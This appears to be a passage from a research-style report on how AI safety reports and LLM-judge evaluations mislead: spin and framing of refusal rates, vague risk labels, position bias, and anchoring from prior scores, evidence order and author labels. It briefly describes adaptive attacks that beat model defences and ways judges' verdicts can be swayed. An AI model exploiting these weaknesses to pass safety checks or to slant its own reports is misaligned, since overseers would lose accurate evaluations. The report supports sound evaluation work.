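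The Japanese researchers asked readers whether the conclusion was valid, while Boutron and colleagues asked whether the treatment worked. The results may be compatible, because a reader can doubt a claim and still be influenced by it. If so, a safety reviewer who criticises a developer's reasoning could still end up closer to the developer's conclusion than the evidence warrants.

Doctors who had led clinical research were less likely to accept an overstated conclusion, but also less likely to accept an accurate one. Of these doctors, 33% rated an overstated conclusion at least 5 out of 10 and 50% rated an accurate one that highly, compared with 51% and 63% of other doctors. The researchers were therefore only slightly better at telling the two apart. Doctors with longer careers were more likely to accept an overstated conclusion, perhaps because many had trained before Japanese medical schools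 had to teach students how to appraise evidence.

The general public may be much easier to sway than cancer clinicians. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin"*, Boutron reports experiments in which patients and caregivers read health news stories with or without spin. In the experiment about late-stage drug trials, they rated the treatment's benefit at 7.2 with spin and 4.9 without. Across the three experiments, the effects were between about 0.7 and 0.9 standard deviations, roughly three times as large as among the clinicians. The clinicians read different material, so expertise may explain only part of this gap. People who learn about an AI model from the news are in a similar position to these patients and caregivers, and they rarely have the test results in front of them.

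Most research on spin has not studied readers. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* reviewed 35 reports in 2017 and found only two that had examined how spin affects interpretation.

### 95% refused or 5% answered

A report can also influence readers without exaggeration, through the choice between "95% refused" and "5% answered". *Designing Human-AI Systems* (2024) calls this attribute framing, because only the description of a single feature changes.

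In a well-known 1982 experiment with a very similar pair of numbers, Barbara McNeil, Amos Tversky and colleagues asked people to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery had better long-term results but a higher immediate risk. Some participants read that 90 out of 100 patients survive the surgery, and others that 10 out of 100 die. Radiation was the choice of 18% of those given the survival figures and 44% of those given the death figures, and the wording affected doctors as much as patients.

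This is stronger evidence than a shift in ratings, because people made different choices. However, both treatments were reasonable options, and framing probably matters less when the evidence clearly favours one side. Readers may also infer something from the wording, as they do with "75% lean" beef. For example, a developer that writes "answered 5%" might seem to be admitting that 5% is too high.

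The wording of the question may also affect what readers decide. The Spanish auditors were more sensitive to new findings when they judged a company's chance of survival than when they judged its chance of failure. A committee that asks "Is this model safe?" could therefore respond to the same findings differently from one that asks "Is this model dangerous?"

Neither a 95% refusal rate nor a 5% answer rate shows how many harmful requests a model answers. If people send it one million harmful requests, a 5% answer rate means 50,000 answers. If the next model refuses 99%, the refusal rate rises by only four percentage points, but the number of answers falls by 80%, to 10,000. A developer could make the same improvement look modest or dramatic by choosing which figure to report.

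An average rate is also a poor guide to the risk from a determined attacker, who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 20 attempts would give the attacker a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better. Samadi describes tests of Google's Gemini in which attacks adapted to the model's defences did at least as well as fixed attacks in 16 of 24 combinations of attack and defence. A refusal rate measured with fixed attacks could therefore make a defence look stronger than it is.

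Counts can mislead as well. The 50,000 answers might mostly contain information that anyone could find in a library, while a single detailed answer about a biological weapon could be far worse than all of them. A useful report would give the rate, the expected number of cases and the severity of the worst ones. It would also use the same frame throughout. *Designing Human-AI Systems* suggests this for recruitment software, which could rewrite candidates' details so that they are all in positive terms or all in negative terms. If a safety report gives "95% refused" for one model and "8% answered" for another, readers have to do arithmetic to see which is safer.

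### How low is "very low"?

Developers often give risk ratings in words, which readers can interpret differently. The best evidence on this comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. In its reports, the IPCC defines "very unlikely" as a probability below 10% and "very likely" as one above 90%.

In 2009, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked people what probabilities sentences from an IPCC report conveyed. Their answers were less extreme than the IPCC intended, even when they had access to the official definitions. Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in a 2014 study covering 24 countries and 17 languages. Putting the numerical range next to each term brought people's interpretations closer to the definitions and helped them distinguish between the terms.

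If readers treat AI risk labels the same way, they will take "very low" to mean a higher probability than the developer intended, which would make them more cautious. This is far from certain, because the participants were members of the public reading about climate change, and the terms they interpreted described only likelihood. A label such as "low risk" may combine the probability of harm with its severity, and it often has no published definition against which to judge readers' interpretations.

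An undefined label can hide disagreement inside a committee. Two members might both accept that the risk of a catastrophe is "very low" when one means 1 in 10,000 and the other means 1 in 50, estimates that differ by a factor of 200. A range such as "below 1 in 1,000" would expose the disagreement, and the IPCC studies suggest that it should appear beside the label every time, not in a glossary. However, the range could act as an anchor and might suggest more precision than the developer can justify.

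### The case for summaries

Removing the headline and summary would not give readers a neutral view of the evidence, because people who can't find the main points in a long document may base their decision on whatever they happen to notice. In the Bogucka experiment, members of the public averaged 1.57 arguments per email after reading the full report and 2.34 after reading the card. Even developers' emails averaged only 2.17 out of 5 with the report, which typically meant a weak recommendation and little detail about risks. One developer complained that the report "didn't advise in any direction".

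These participants spent less than ten minutes on each task on average. A release committee should take much longer, but a system card is also far longer than the reports the participants read. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* points out that in medicine, clinicians and policymakers often rely on abstracts because full articles take too long to read or are hard to get. Many readers of safety reports will likewise rely on summaries, whatever the developer recommends.

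Bogucka and colleagues do not want cards to replace full reports, especially when a company must prove it complies with the law. Gilbert, Adler and colleagues argue that labels for health AI should link to more detailed information, and that developers should test the labels on users. Links only help people who follow them, so the summary itself needs enough evidence for readers to question its conclusion. The Japanese doctors had the main result a few lines above the conclusion and typically took less than three minutes to read the abstract and rate it. Readers have a much harder job when a report gives a risk rating on page 5 and describes the test that casts doubt on that rating on page 53.

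## Do LLM judges prefer an answer because of where it stands?

Readers of a safety report usually see scores rather than the thousands of responses behind them, and often no human has read most of those responses. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM judges as the primary way to evaluate safety at scale. If a judge's verdict depends on where an answer appears in its prompt, the headline score can be wrong before anyone writes the report.

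### How a judge gives its verdict

In pairwise judging, the prompt contains a question and two answers. The judge picks the better answer or, if the prompt allows it, calls a tie. In pointwise judging, the judge reads one answer and scores it. A rubric tells the judge what each score means, or lists several criteria to score separately.

Pairwise judging suits questions such as whether a new model behaves better than its predecessor. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) describes pairwise comparisons, including some about harmful stereotypes. A language model read two responses and chose A if the first reinforced a stereotype more, B if the second did, and C if they were similar. The model strongly preferred either A or B, even when the researchers swapped the responses. Which letter it preferred depended on the feature and the wording.

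Other safety tests use a rubric to grade one response at a time, for example on how harmful it is. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, point out that organisations use different judges and protocols in their safety tests, which makes it hard to compare models. Position bias, a judge's preference for an option because of its place in the prompt, adds to this problem if it differs between judges. (Earlier scores in the prompt and the order of evidence within a case can also sway a judge, as the next section explains.)

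### One hundred pairs in two orders

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model, A, gives safer answers than its old model, B. An LLM judge compares their answers to 100 prompts, always with A's answer first. On 60 of the pairs, the judge would pick the same model in either order, choosing A for 30 and B for 30. On the other 40, it picks whichever answer comes first.

| Pairs | Winner when A is first | Winner when B is first |
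|---|---|---|
| 30 | A | A |
| 30 | B | B |
| 40 | A | B |
| A's share of wins | 70% | 30% |

The developer could truthfully report that the judge found the new model safer in 70% of comparisons. If the developer had put B's answers first, the figure would have been 30%. The average of the two figures is 50%.

Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the verdict stays the same after a swap, which here is 60%. The swap-flip rate, here 40%, is the share on which the judge picks the same slot in both orders and so changes its winner. If the judge can call a tie, it may do so in only one order, which is also inconsistent but doesn't count as a flip.

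Some researchers instead measure how far the first slot's share of wins is from 50%. In this example, the first slot wins 70% of the time across both orders, so the bias is 20 percentage points. But a low average bias doesn't guarantee reliable verdicts, because opposite biases cancel out. If the judge had picked the first slot in both orders on 20 pairs and the second slot in both orders on another 20, this measure would be zero, even though 40% of the verdicts would depend on order.

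Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, show why a single order is not enough. In their model, the log-odds that the judge picks A are the sum of two terms, one for quality and one for position:

A first: log-odds = quality + bias

B first: log-odds = quality − bias

Half the sum of the two lines gives the quality term, and half the difference gives the bias. With A first, a 70% win rate has log-odds of about 0.85, which could be all quality, all bias or a mixture. The 30% win rate in the other order has log-odds of −0.85, so the quality term is zero. (Zhang and colleagues derive this for the judge's probabilities on a single pair, so applying it to the totals is only an illustration.)

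Still, an average of 50% does not show that the two models are equally safe. Even if all 60 consistent verdicts are right, the other 40 don't show which answer is safer, and averaging gives half of them to each model. Model A could be safer on anywhere from 30% to 70% of the prompts. Reporting "30 wins, 30 losses and 40 undecided" is more informative than reporting "50%".

### How often the winner changes

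*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Peiyi Wang and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration of position bias. Wang and colleagues had judges compare answers to 80 questions from two chatbots, ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, and checked the verdicts against those of three human annotators. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a widely used set of test questions for chatbots. When Zheng and colleagues used Vicuna-13B as a judge, it was consistent on only 11% to 16% of pairs, partly because it often failed to answer in the required format. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) was a larger study. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that flip rates in this earlier research ranged from 25% to 50%.

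Norman and colleagues tested 21 more recent judges in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, the first answer's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but by 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. The researchers measured flip rates for 16 of the judges. The median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark on which one answer is objectively correct. The researchers switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4, so those models might do better or worse in normal use.

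*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates. Four language models each summarised 200 Guardian science articles, then revised their summaries to about the same length. Four judges compared every pair of summaries of the same article in both orders and could not call a tie. When the article came before the two summaries, the swap-flip rate ranged from 25% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. When the article came after them, it ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 49% for GPT-5-mini.

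| Judge | Article first: picks first summary twice | Article first: picks second summary twice | Summaries first: picks first summary twice | Summaries first: picks second summary twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

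In seven of the eight cases, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly preferred the first summary in one layout and the second in the other, so a tester could not correct its verdicts by assuming that it always favours the same position.

GPT-4o-mini also favours different positions in different studies. It favoured the second summary in both of Zarei's layouts, and Zhang and colleagues found that it and Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second slot when judging news summaries. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini compare two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. The first answer won most of the comparisons on 21 questions (72%). For GPT-4.1-mini, it did so on 17 (59%), which could easily be chance. The four-question gap is weak evidence that the two judges differ. Yagubyan's average "flip rate" of 13.6% measures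 how often a judge disagrees with its own majority verdict when it repeats a comparison, not how often its verdict changes when the answers are swapped.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a test suite called SAGE, reports the results most relevant to safety. In an initial check on 1,120 pairs of answers, swapping the order changed Llama3-8B-Instruct's verdict on 76.2% of pairs, Qwen3-4B's on 44.4% and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's on 25.3%. These rates include pairs that the judge called a tie in only one order, so they are not directly comparable with Zarei's.

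Feng and colleagues then tested 13 judges on several types of question, including a safety category. When the answers came from six models of very different ability, Gemini-2.5-Pro was inconsistent on 10.0% of the safety pairs and GPT-5-Chat on 12.1%. When all the answers came from one model, the rates rose to 26.8% and 28.6%. A developer's comparison of two versions of the same model is probably closer to the second case.

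Human judges were not clearly better. Across all question types, pairs of verdicts from graduate-level annotators were inconsistent 14.5% of the time on the easier set and 33.2% on the harder one. But a different person judged each order, so these figures include ordinary disagreement between people. The models' figures also include some random variation.

### Position bias with one answer

Grading answers one at a time prevents a judge from favoring the first or second answer in a pair, but the order of the scores in the rubric could still affect its choice. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, treat a rubric as a multiple-choice question whose options are the possible scores. They gave six judges a five-point rubric in ten different orders, with each score appearing in each position twice. Across those orders, a judge unaffected by position would choose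 the score in each position 20% of the time, whatever scores the texts deserved.

On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first option, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B chose each close to 20% of the time. For five of the six judges, the bias was smallest with three or five options and larger with two or nine, so a simple pass-or-fail rubric would not avoid the problem.

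The order of the criteria also affects scores. When the prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, moving a criterion up or down the list reliably changed its average score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The largest shift was 0.80 points on a five-point scale. If a safety test had a pass mark of 4, a shift of that size could turn a failing 3.6 into a passing 4.4.

Xu and colleagues also used the scores to rank four answers to the same prompt. Averaging over several orders of the rubric, instead of using only the standard order, changed the top answer on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, which showed almost no overall preference for any position, the top answer changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. Its errors on individual answers may have cancelled out in the average but still been large enough to change which one ranked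 first.

### Attention, near-ties and labels

One proposed cause is the way language models process text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a mechanism called attention determines how much each token draws on the others. Most models have a causal mask, which lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so early text feeds into everything that follows.

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), Xinyi Wu and colleagues show that this advantage builds up over a model's layers. A text of three tokens is enough to see why. After one layer, information can reach the third token by one path from each of the three. After two layers, there are three paths from the first token, two from the second and one from the third. After three layers, there are six, three and one. (Real models give the paths different weights, so these counts do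 not directly measure influence.)

Many models also have the opposite bias, towards recent text, because the way they encode the distance between tokens weakens attention to distant text. *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) attributes the overall bias to the interaction between this effect, the causal mask and "attention sinks", the tendency of models to attend heavily to the first few tokens regardless of their meaning.

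In controlled experiments, Wu and colleagues reproduced position biases seen in real models, so there is good evidence that these mechanisms affect attention. The mechanisms are less useful for predicting a judge's verdicts, because they are consistent with a preference for either the first or the last answer. They also don't explain on their own why Xu's judges favoured opposite ends of the same rubric.

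Another explanation is that judges fall back on position when they can't tell which answer is better. Feng's experiment supports this. It kept the questions the same and changed only how similar the answers were, and inconsistency roughly tripled when the answers were closer in quality. Xu and colleagues also report Shi's finding that the gap in quality between two answers strongly affects position bias, while the difference in length does not.

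Zarei's evidence on near-ties is more ambiguous. The pairs on which judges flipped had an average text similarity of 0.876, barely higher than the 0.868 for the rest. Zarei and colleagues think almost all the pairs were close enough that position could decide the verdict. This is plausible, but similar wording doesn't always mean similar quality, and they had no human ratings to check against. Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on the harder benchmark, so difficulty alone isn't enough to cause flips either.

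Some apparent position bias may be a preference for a label. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey reports that eight models chose "Response B" over "Response A" about 61% of the time. Neutral labels such as "ID_123" reduced the bias by 4 to 7 percentage points, though a clear preference often remained.

### Swapping and averaging

Running every comparison in both orders is the most dependable remedy, because it removes the effect of a preference for either position from the overall win rate, whatever the cause of that preference. However, it doubles the number of judgments. Randomizing the order takes only one judgment per comparison and makes the win rate fair on average, but it does not show which individual verdicts depended on order.

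When a verdict flips, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends declaring a tie or sending the case to a human. For safety tests, human review is usually the better choice, because a tie could hide a dangerous answer. In the 100-pair example, a person would read 40 pairs instead of 100.

A tester who can see the judge's probabilities can combine them more cautiously. The stereotype test used the lower of the two probabilities that each response received across the two orders, did the same for a tie, and rescaled the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the judge always gives 70% to the first response, 20% to the second and 10% to a tie. Each response then has a minimum of 20% and the tie has 10%, which rescale to 40%, 40% and 20%. This correctly removes the judge's apparent confidence, which came only from the order of the responses.

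Swapping works because the tester controls the order. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that comparisons alone cannot separate an answer's quality from a judge's preference for how it is presented. Testers also need an extra assumption, some trusted human labels, or control over the presentation. Length is harder to control than order, because testers can't swap the lengths of two answers without rewriting them.

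For a rubric, the equivalent of swapping is averaging over several orders. In Xu's experiments, averaging over three orders produced 70% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten orders produced, and five produced 87%. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. But the improvement was statistically reliable in only 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and most of those 8 involved strongly biased judges.

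Repeating the same order is a poor substitute for varying it. Ten repetitions achieved only 8% of the improvement. In Norman's study, Qwen 3 8B had the most repeatable verdicts of any judge but also the largest position bias. So a developer that says its judge gave the same result every time has not shown that the result is right.

A judge can pass a swap test and still be inaccurate. Alloula and colleagues tested 13 judges on safety and found that the judges rarely changed their evaluations when new context or a different definition of safety conflicted with what they already treated as safe. A judge like this could give the same wrong verdict in both orders.

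### Allowing ties

Forcing a judge to choose between two answers can hide that it rates them equally. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot reveal how many pairs are ties. If each answer wins half the time, for instance, all the pairs could be ties, or none of them.

Offering a tie is not enough, however. Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option and counted every pair on which the verdicts in the two orders disagreed, including those with a tie in only one order. Disagreement rose in six of the eight settings. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, it rose from 27.1% to 39.2%. The model flipped between winners less often, but on 26.4% of pairs it called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 called a tie on only one of 1,200 pairs in the same layout, yet its disagreement rose from 53.2% to 69.8%, so just mentioning the option seems to have changed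 which answers it picked as winners.

Allowing ties helped more when the judges also had to reflect. They first wrote a separate analysis of each summary, then used these to compare the summaries on four criteria, such as factual consistency. This reduced disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with judging the same criteria without reflection or a tie option. But the judges now named the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and called a tie both times on more than half.

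Those ties may be correct, since the summaries were so alike. But a judge that always answered "Equal" would have perfect position consistency and would never detect that a new model had become less safe. A report that uses this method should therefore include how often the judge picked the same winner in both orders.

### Better prompts and more judges

Asking the judge to write a rubric for each question and apply it to every pair of answers also helps. In Feng's study, this reduced inconsistency by 16.1%, perhaps because it stopped the judge from changing its criteria between pairs. More reasoning helped a little in Feng's study but had mixed effects on rubric bias in Xu's experiments. Panels of different judges were usually slightly more consistent than their best member, but they can't be relied on to remove a bias that most members share. Having copies of one model debate each other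 often made the results worse.

The simplest approach is to tell the judge to ignore the order of the answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends this, alongside swapping the answers. Xu and colleagues found that such an instruction left 99% of the bias in place. Showing the judge worked examples of the best and worst scores reduced the bias by about a third.

Telling a judge to avoid position bias can backfire. When Padolsey gave models this instruction and labelled the options "(A)" and "(B)", their preference for the second option rose by more than 5 percentage points. Similar instructions had different effects with other labels. The models date from 2025 and the post gives few details of the design, so current judges may respond differently, and a tester can find out only by running the new prompt with the options in both orders.

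## Do earlier scores and evidence order sway a language model's verdict?

Testers can cancel out a judge's preference for the first or last answer by swapping the answers. But other things in the prompt may also affect the verdict, such as a score from an earlier round of grading, the judge's own verdicts on other items or the name of the author. And when a case has evidence on both sides, one side has to come first, which may also matter. Researchers have tested each of these on language models, though not with AI safety reports.

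### A low score from an earlier round

In many automated systems, one model writes a text, a judge grades it, and a text that fails goes back for revision. The judge may then see the old score when it grades the new version. Kapetanovic and colleagues simulated this situation by having eight judges grade 20 texts using three different prompts. The first prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. The second added that the text was a revision. The third also gave an attempt number and a random prior score between 0 and 3.99, below the pass mark of 4.

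Each judge graded each text 400 times with each prompt, 100 times at each of four randomness settings. Of the 192,000 attempts, 185,271 produced a usable score. The table shows how results with the third prompt differed from those with the first.

| Judge | Change in average score (0 to 5) | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
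| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The fall in score was statistically significant for every judge except Llama-3.1-8B, though only just for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B. The two rises in pass rate could easily be due to chance. The effect sizes are also uncertain because there were only 20 texts. Claude's true fall, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25 to 1.14 points. The average effect was smallest for code review, at 0.05 points, and ranged from 0.28 to 0.34 points for summaries, creative writing and factual answers.

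The judges were not told that the prior scores were random, and a real score of 2 would have been some reason for a judge to lower its own score. But if a system then treats the new score as independent, it counts part of the old score twice.

All the prior scores were failing, so the experiment doesn't show whether a high score would raise a judge's score as much as a low one lowered it. The third prompt also contained an attempt number and a differently arranged block of text, so the prior score may not have caused the whole effect. Isolating its effect would require a matching prompt with an irrelevant number in the same place.

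### Wrong labels on real messages

Kapetanovic and colleagues measured accuracy on messaging-campaign data in which humans had labelled each message as compliant, "drifting" or prohibited. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of these messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of them (21.62%) when it judged them without seeing the classifier's label, but only 25 (11.26%) when it saw that label.

GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong label as the classifier on 66% of these messages when it had not seen the classifier's label, and on 82% when it had. Seeing the label therefore doesn't explain most of their agreement. The messages may have been hard, leading both models to make similar mistakes. Agreement from a second model is weak confirmation even if that model hasn't seen the first model's label.

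A made-up wrong label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on the other 219 messages, which the classifier had got right. The model classified 167 of them correctly on its own, but switched to the wrong label on 17 of those (10.18%) when shown it.

Every message in this second set was either drifting or prohibited, and the researchers randomly picked one of the two wrong labels for each, so about half of the false labels must have been "compliant". This makes the test unusually relevant to overly reassuring safety reports, but the researchers do not give separate results for those messages.

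### Guilty evidence first or last

A safety report contains both evidence of danger and evidence of safety, so it is more like a criminal case than a single prior score. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) tested how GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 handle such mixed evidence. This is probably the closest experiment to having a model judge a mixed safety report.

The study used simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases. Each case began with the charges, followed by one block of incriminating evidence and one block of exonerating evidence, in either order. The model rated the defendant's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In a random half of the trials, it also gave a rating after the first block. Each model judged 720 trials with the basic instructions. The comparison data came from an earlier study of 120 people in Poland, including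 judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people with no legal training.

| Who judged | One rating, incriminating evidence first | One rating, incriminating evidence last | Two ratings, incriminating evidence first | Two ratings, incriminating evidence last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 4.24 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 4.75 | 5.35 |
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 4.00 | 5.77 |

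These are average final ratings. Both models and the human participants thought the defendant more likely to be guilty when the incriminating evidence came last, so all of them showed recency. With a single rating, the gap between the two orders was 1.23 points for GPT-4o, 0.84 for people and only 0.23 for GPT-5.2. (The mix of cases varied slightly between conditions, so the raw gaps are approximate, but the recency effect remained reliable in both models after the researchers allowed for this.)

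The gap was wider for all three when they had to give a rating halfway through, at 1.80 points for GPT-4o, 1.77 for people and 0.60 for GPT-5.2. This fits the belief-adjustment model, which predicts later evidence to count more when people judge evidence piece by piece. Asking a language model to score each chapter of a report before giving an overall score might therefore make the order of the chapters matter more.

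The extra halfway rating also raised GPT-4o's final guilt rating in both orders, an effect it didn't have on people. Bessis and colleagues suggest that the model may have anchored on its own first answer. That could explain the rise when the incriminating evidence came first, since the halfway rating was presumably high, but not when the exonerating evidence came first, because a low halfway rating should have pulled the final one down.

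GPT-5.2, the newer model, was much less sensitive to order, but two models from one company are too few to establish a trend. Like Qiao and Lagnado's experiment, this one had no correct answers to check the ratings against.

### Holding on to the first answer

Language models do not always give more weight to what they read last. *DERELAB* (2026) tests them on conclusions that new information can overturn. In one type of problem, a general rule holds until an exception turns up. In conversations where the correct answer changed, GPT-5.1 kept its first answer 43% of the time and Qwen3-32B 48%.

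These problems have right answers, so holding on to the first answer was a mistake. GPT-5.1 made this mistake in only 5% of conversations about a second type of problem, which involved inherited properties, and GPT-5-mini almost never made it on either type. Whether a model overweights its first impression or the latest evidence seems to depend on both the model and the task, so a tester can't safely apply one standard correction.

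### Judging many items in one conversation

A safety test may produce thousands of responses, and grading them in one long conversation is cheaper than starting a new one for each. But the model judging them then has its earlier verdicts in its context. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested how this affects 12 models, using 84,088 calls. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. They judged each of 63 items both alone and after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts, which were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly mixed.

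The model's usual answer changed in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. This figure was 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. A few answers would have changed by chance, but models gave the same answer about 97% of the time when they repeatedly judged an item alone. Borderline items, on which a model's answers already varied, most need careful judging, but verdicts on them shifted about twice as much, in standardised terms, as verdicts on items where the model always gave the same answer.

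Temkit concludes that earlier verdicts make models more likely to answer "no", and that negative verdicts have a stronger effect than positive ones. The published numbers don't clearly support this. For a negative history, the bias score is the increase in the share of "no" answers. It averaged −0.113, which taken literally means that "no" became 11 percentage points less common. In a separate test on code, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B became more likely to begin answers with "Yes" after both negative and positive histories. The study gives good evidence that earlier verdicts change later ones, but the direction is uncertain.

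The finding that the position of the earlier verdicts doesn't matter has a similar problem. Temkit put five negatively skewed verdicts at the start of a 50-verdict history, at the end, or spread throughout, with the other 45 evenly mixed, and found almost the same effect each time. But in these two models, a history of only evenly mixed verdicts had about the same effect, so the five skewed verdicts added little in any position.

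The main recommendation is to judge each item in a fresh conversation, which prevents earlier verdicts from biasing the next one in either direction. Earlier verdicts seem to matter more than the length of the conversation. When Temkit replaced the mixed verdicts with general-knowledge questions, the shift shrank from 30 to 5 points for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama 3.2 3B.

### Who wrote it

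A safety report usually has the developer's name on it. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested whether naming an author changes how much a model agrees with a text. Four models rated 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. They rated each statement ten times, once with no source and once with each of nine supposed authors, such as "a person", "a person from China" or a particular language model.

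When the statements had no source, average agreement was above 90% for every model. Attributing them to a person from China lowered average agreement for all four models. It fell most for DeepSeek Reasoner, developed by a Chinese company, with an average drop of 6.18 percentage points. On international politics, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 24 points and Grok 2's by 14.

Kapetanovic and colleagues cite this research for a fall from 95% to 15%, but that drop is far from typical. It comes from DeepSeek's rating of a single statement about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek's explanation for the low rating was that the statement departed from China's official neutrality. The model seems to have based its rating on whether the statement suited its supposed author, not on whether it was convincing.

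Most other labels made little difference. Attributing the text to an unnamed language model changed average agreement by less than one point. Three of the four models agreed slightly less with statements when told they had written them themselves. This is some evidence against a general tendency for models to favour their own work, a tendency that would matter when Anthropic has Claude review its alignment assessments. But agreeing with a political statement is a very different task from finding faults in a technical document, and none of the labels named a company as the author.

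### Random numbers and known facts

The experiments on grading show that earlier judgments can influence a model, but they don't explain why. One possibility is that models react to any number, as people did when they saw Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models on 60 questions, such as how many fjords there are in Norway. Each model first said whether the answer was higher or lower than an anchor, then gave its own estimate.

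The average anchoring index was 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for the very small Llama-3.2-1B. In similar experiments, people usually score between 0.4 and 0.6. The models' figures are probably a little too high because the researchers ignored the sign of the index, which counted shifts away from the anchor as anchoring.

For another 40 questions, the prompt mentioned a clearly irrelevant number, such as the number on which a slot machine had stopped. This number affected answers to 67.5% of questions for Llama-3.2-1B, 12.8% for GPT-4o and 5% for the reasoning model Qwen3-235B.

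The newest models may be more resistant still. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, found that random numbers shifted the estimates of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 only slightly on average. The much smaller Qwen3-8B nearly copied the anchor, with an anchoring index of about 0.95. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one lowered Qwen3-8B's index to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20.

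These results offer limited reassurance about risk assessment because the questions were factual, and a model that knows the answer can ignore a bad hint. The risk of an AI catastrophe has no known answer for a model to rely on. In Jhang's preliminary checks, GPT-6.1 Sol already knew too many of the answers for the main anchoring tests to go ahead with it.

### Inside the model

A language model picks each word or digit of its answer according to probabilities that researchers can sometimes read directly. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that, with no earlier score in the prompt, GPT-4.1 began its score for one piece of creative writing with a 5 about 93% of the time and with a 4 about 7% of the time. When the prompt included a low prior score, the probability of a 4 rose to almost 100%, whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9.

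A prior score of 3.9 did not lead to a higher grade for the creative text than a prior score of 1.0, so GPT-4.1 may have reacted to being told that the text had failed before, rather than to how low the score was. When GPT-4.1 graded a summary, however, its score rose by about 0.27 points for every extra point in the prior score (an anchoring index of 0.27), so the size of the prior score does seem to have mattered in that task. The researchers picked the creative text because it showed a strong effect, so it may be unusual.

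*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) examined the probabilities that six small models assigned to every answer from 0% to 100%. High anchors usually shifted probability toward higher answers. The study also split each prompt into four parts, including the anchor, and ran all 16 combinations to measure the anchor's average contribution. Models whose answers shifted more did not always show a larger contribution from the anchor, so other parts of the prompt, or the way the parts combine, must also matter.

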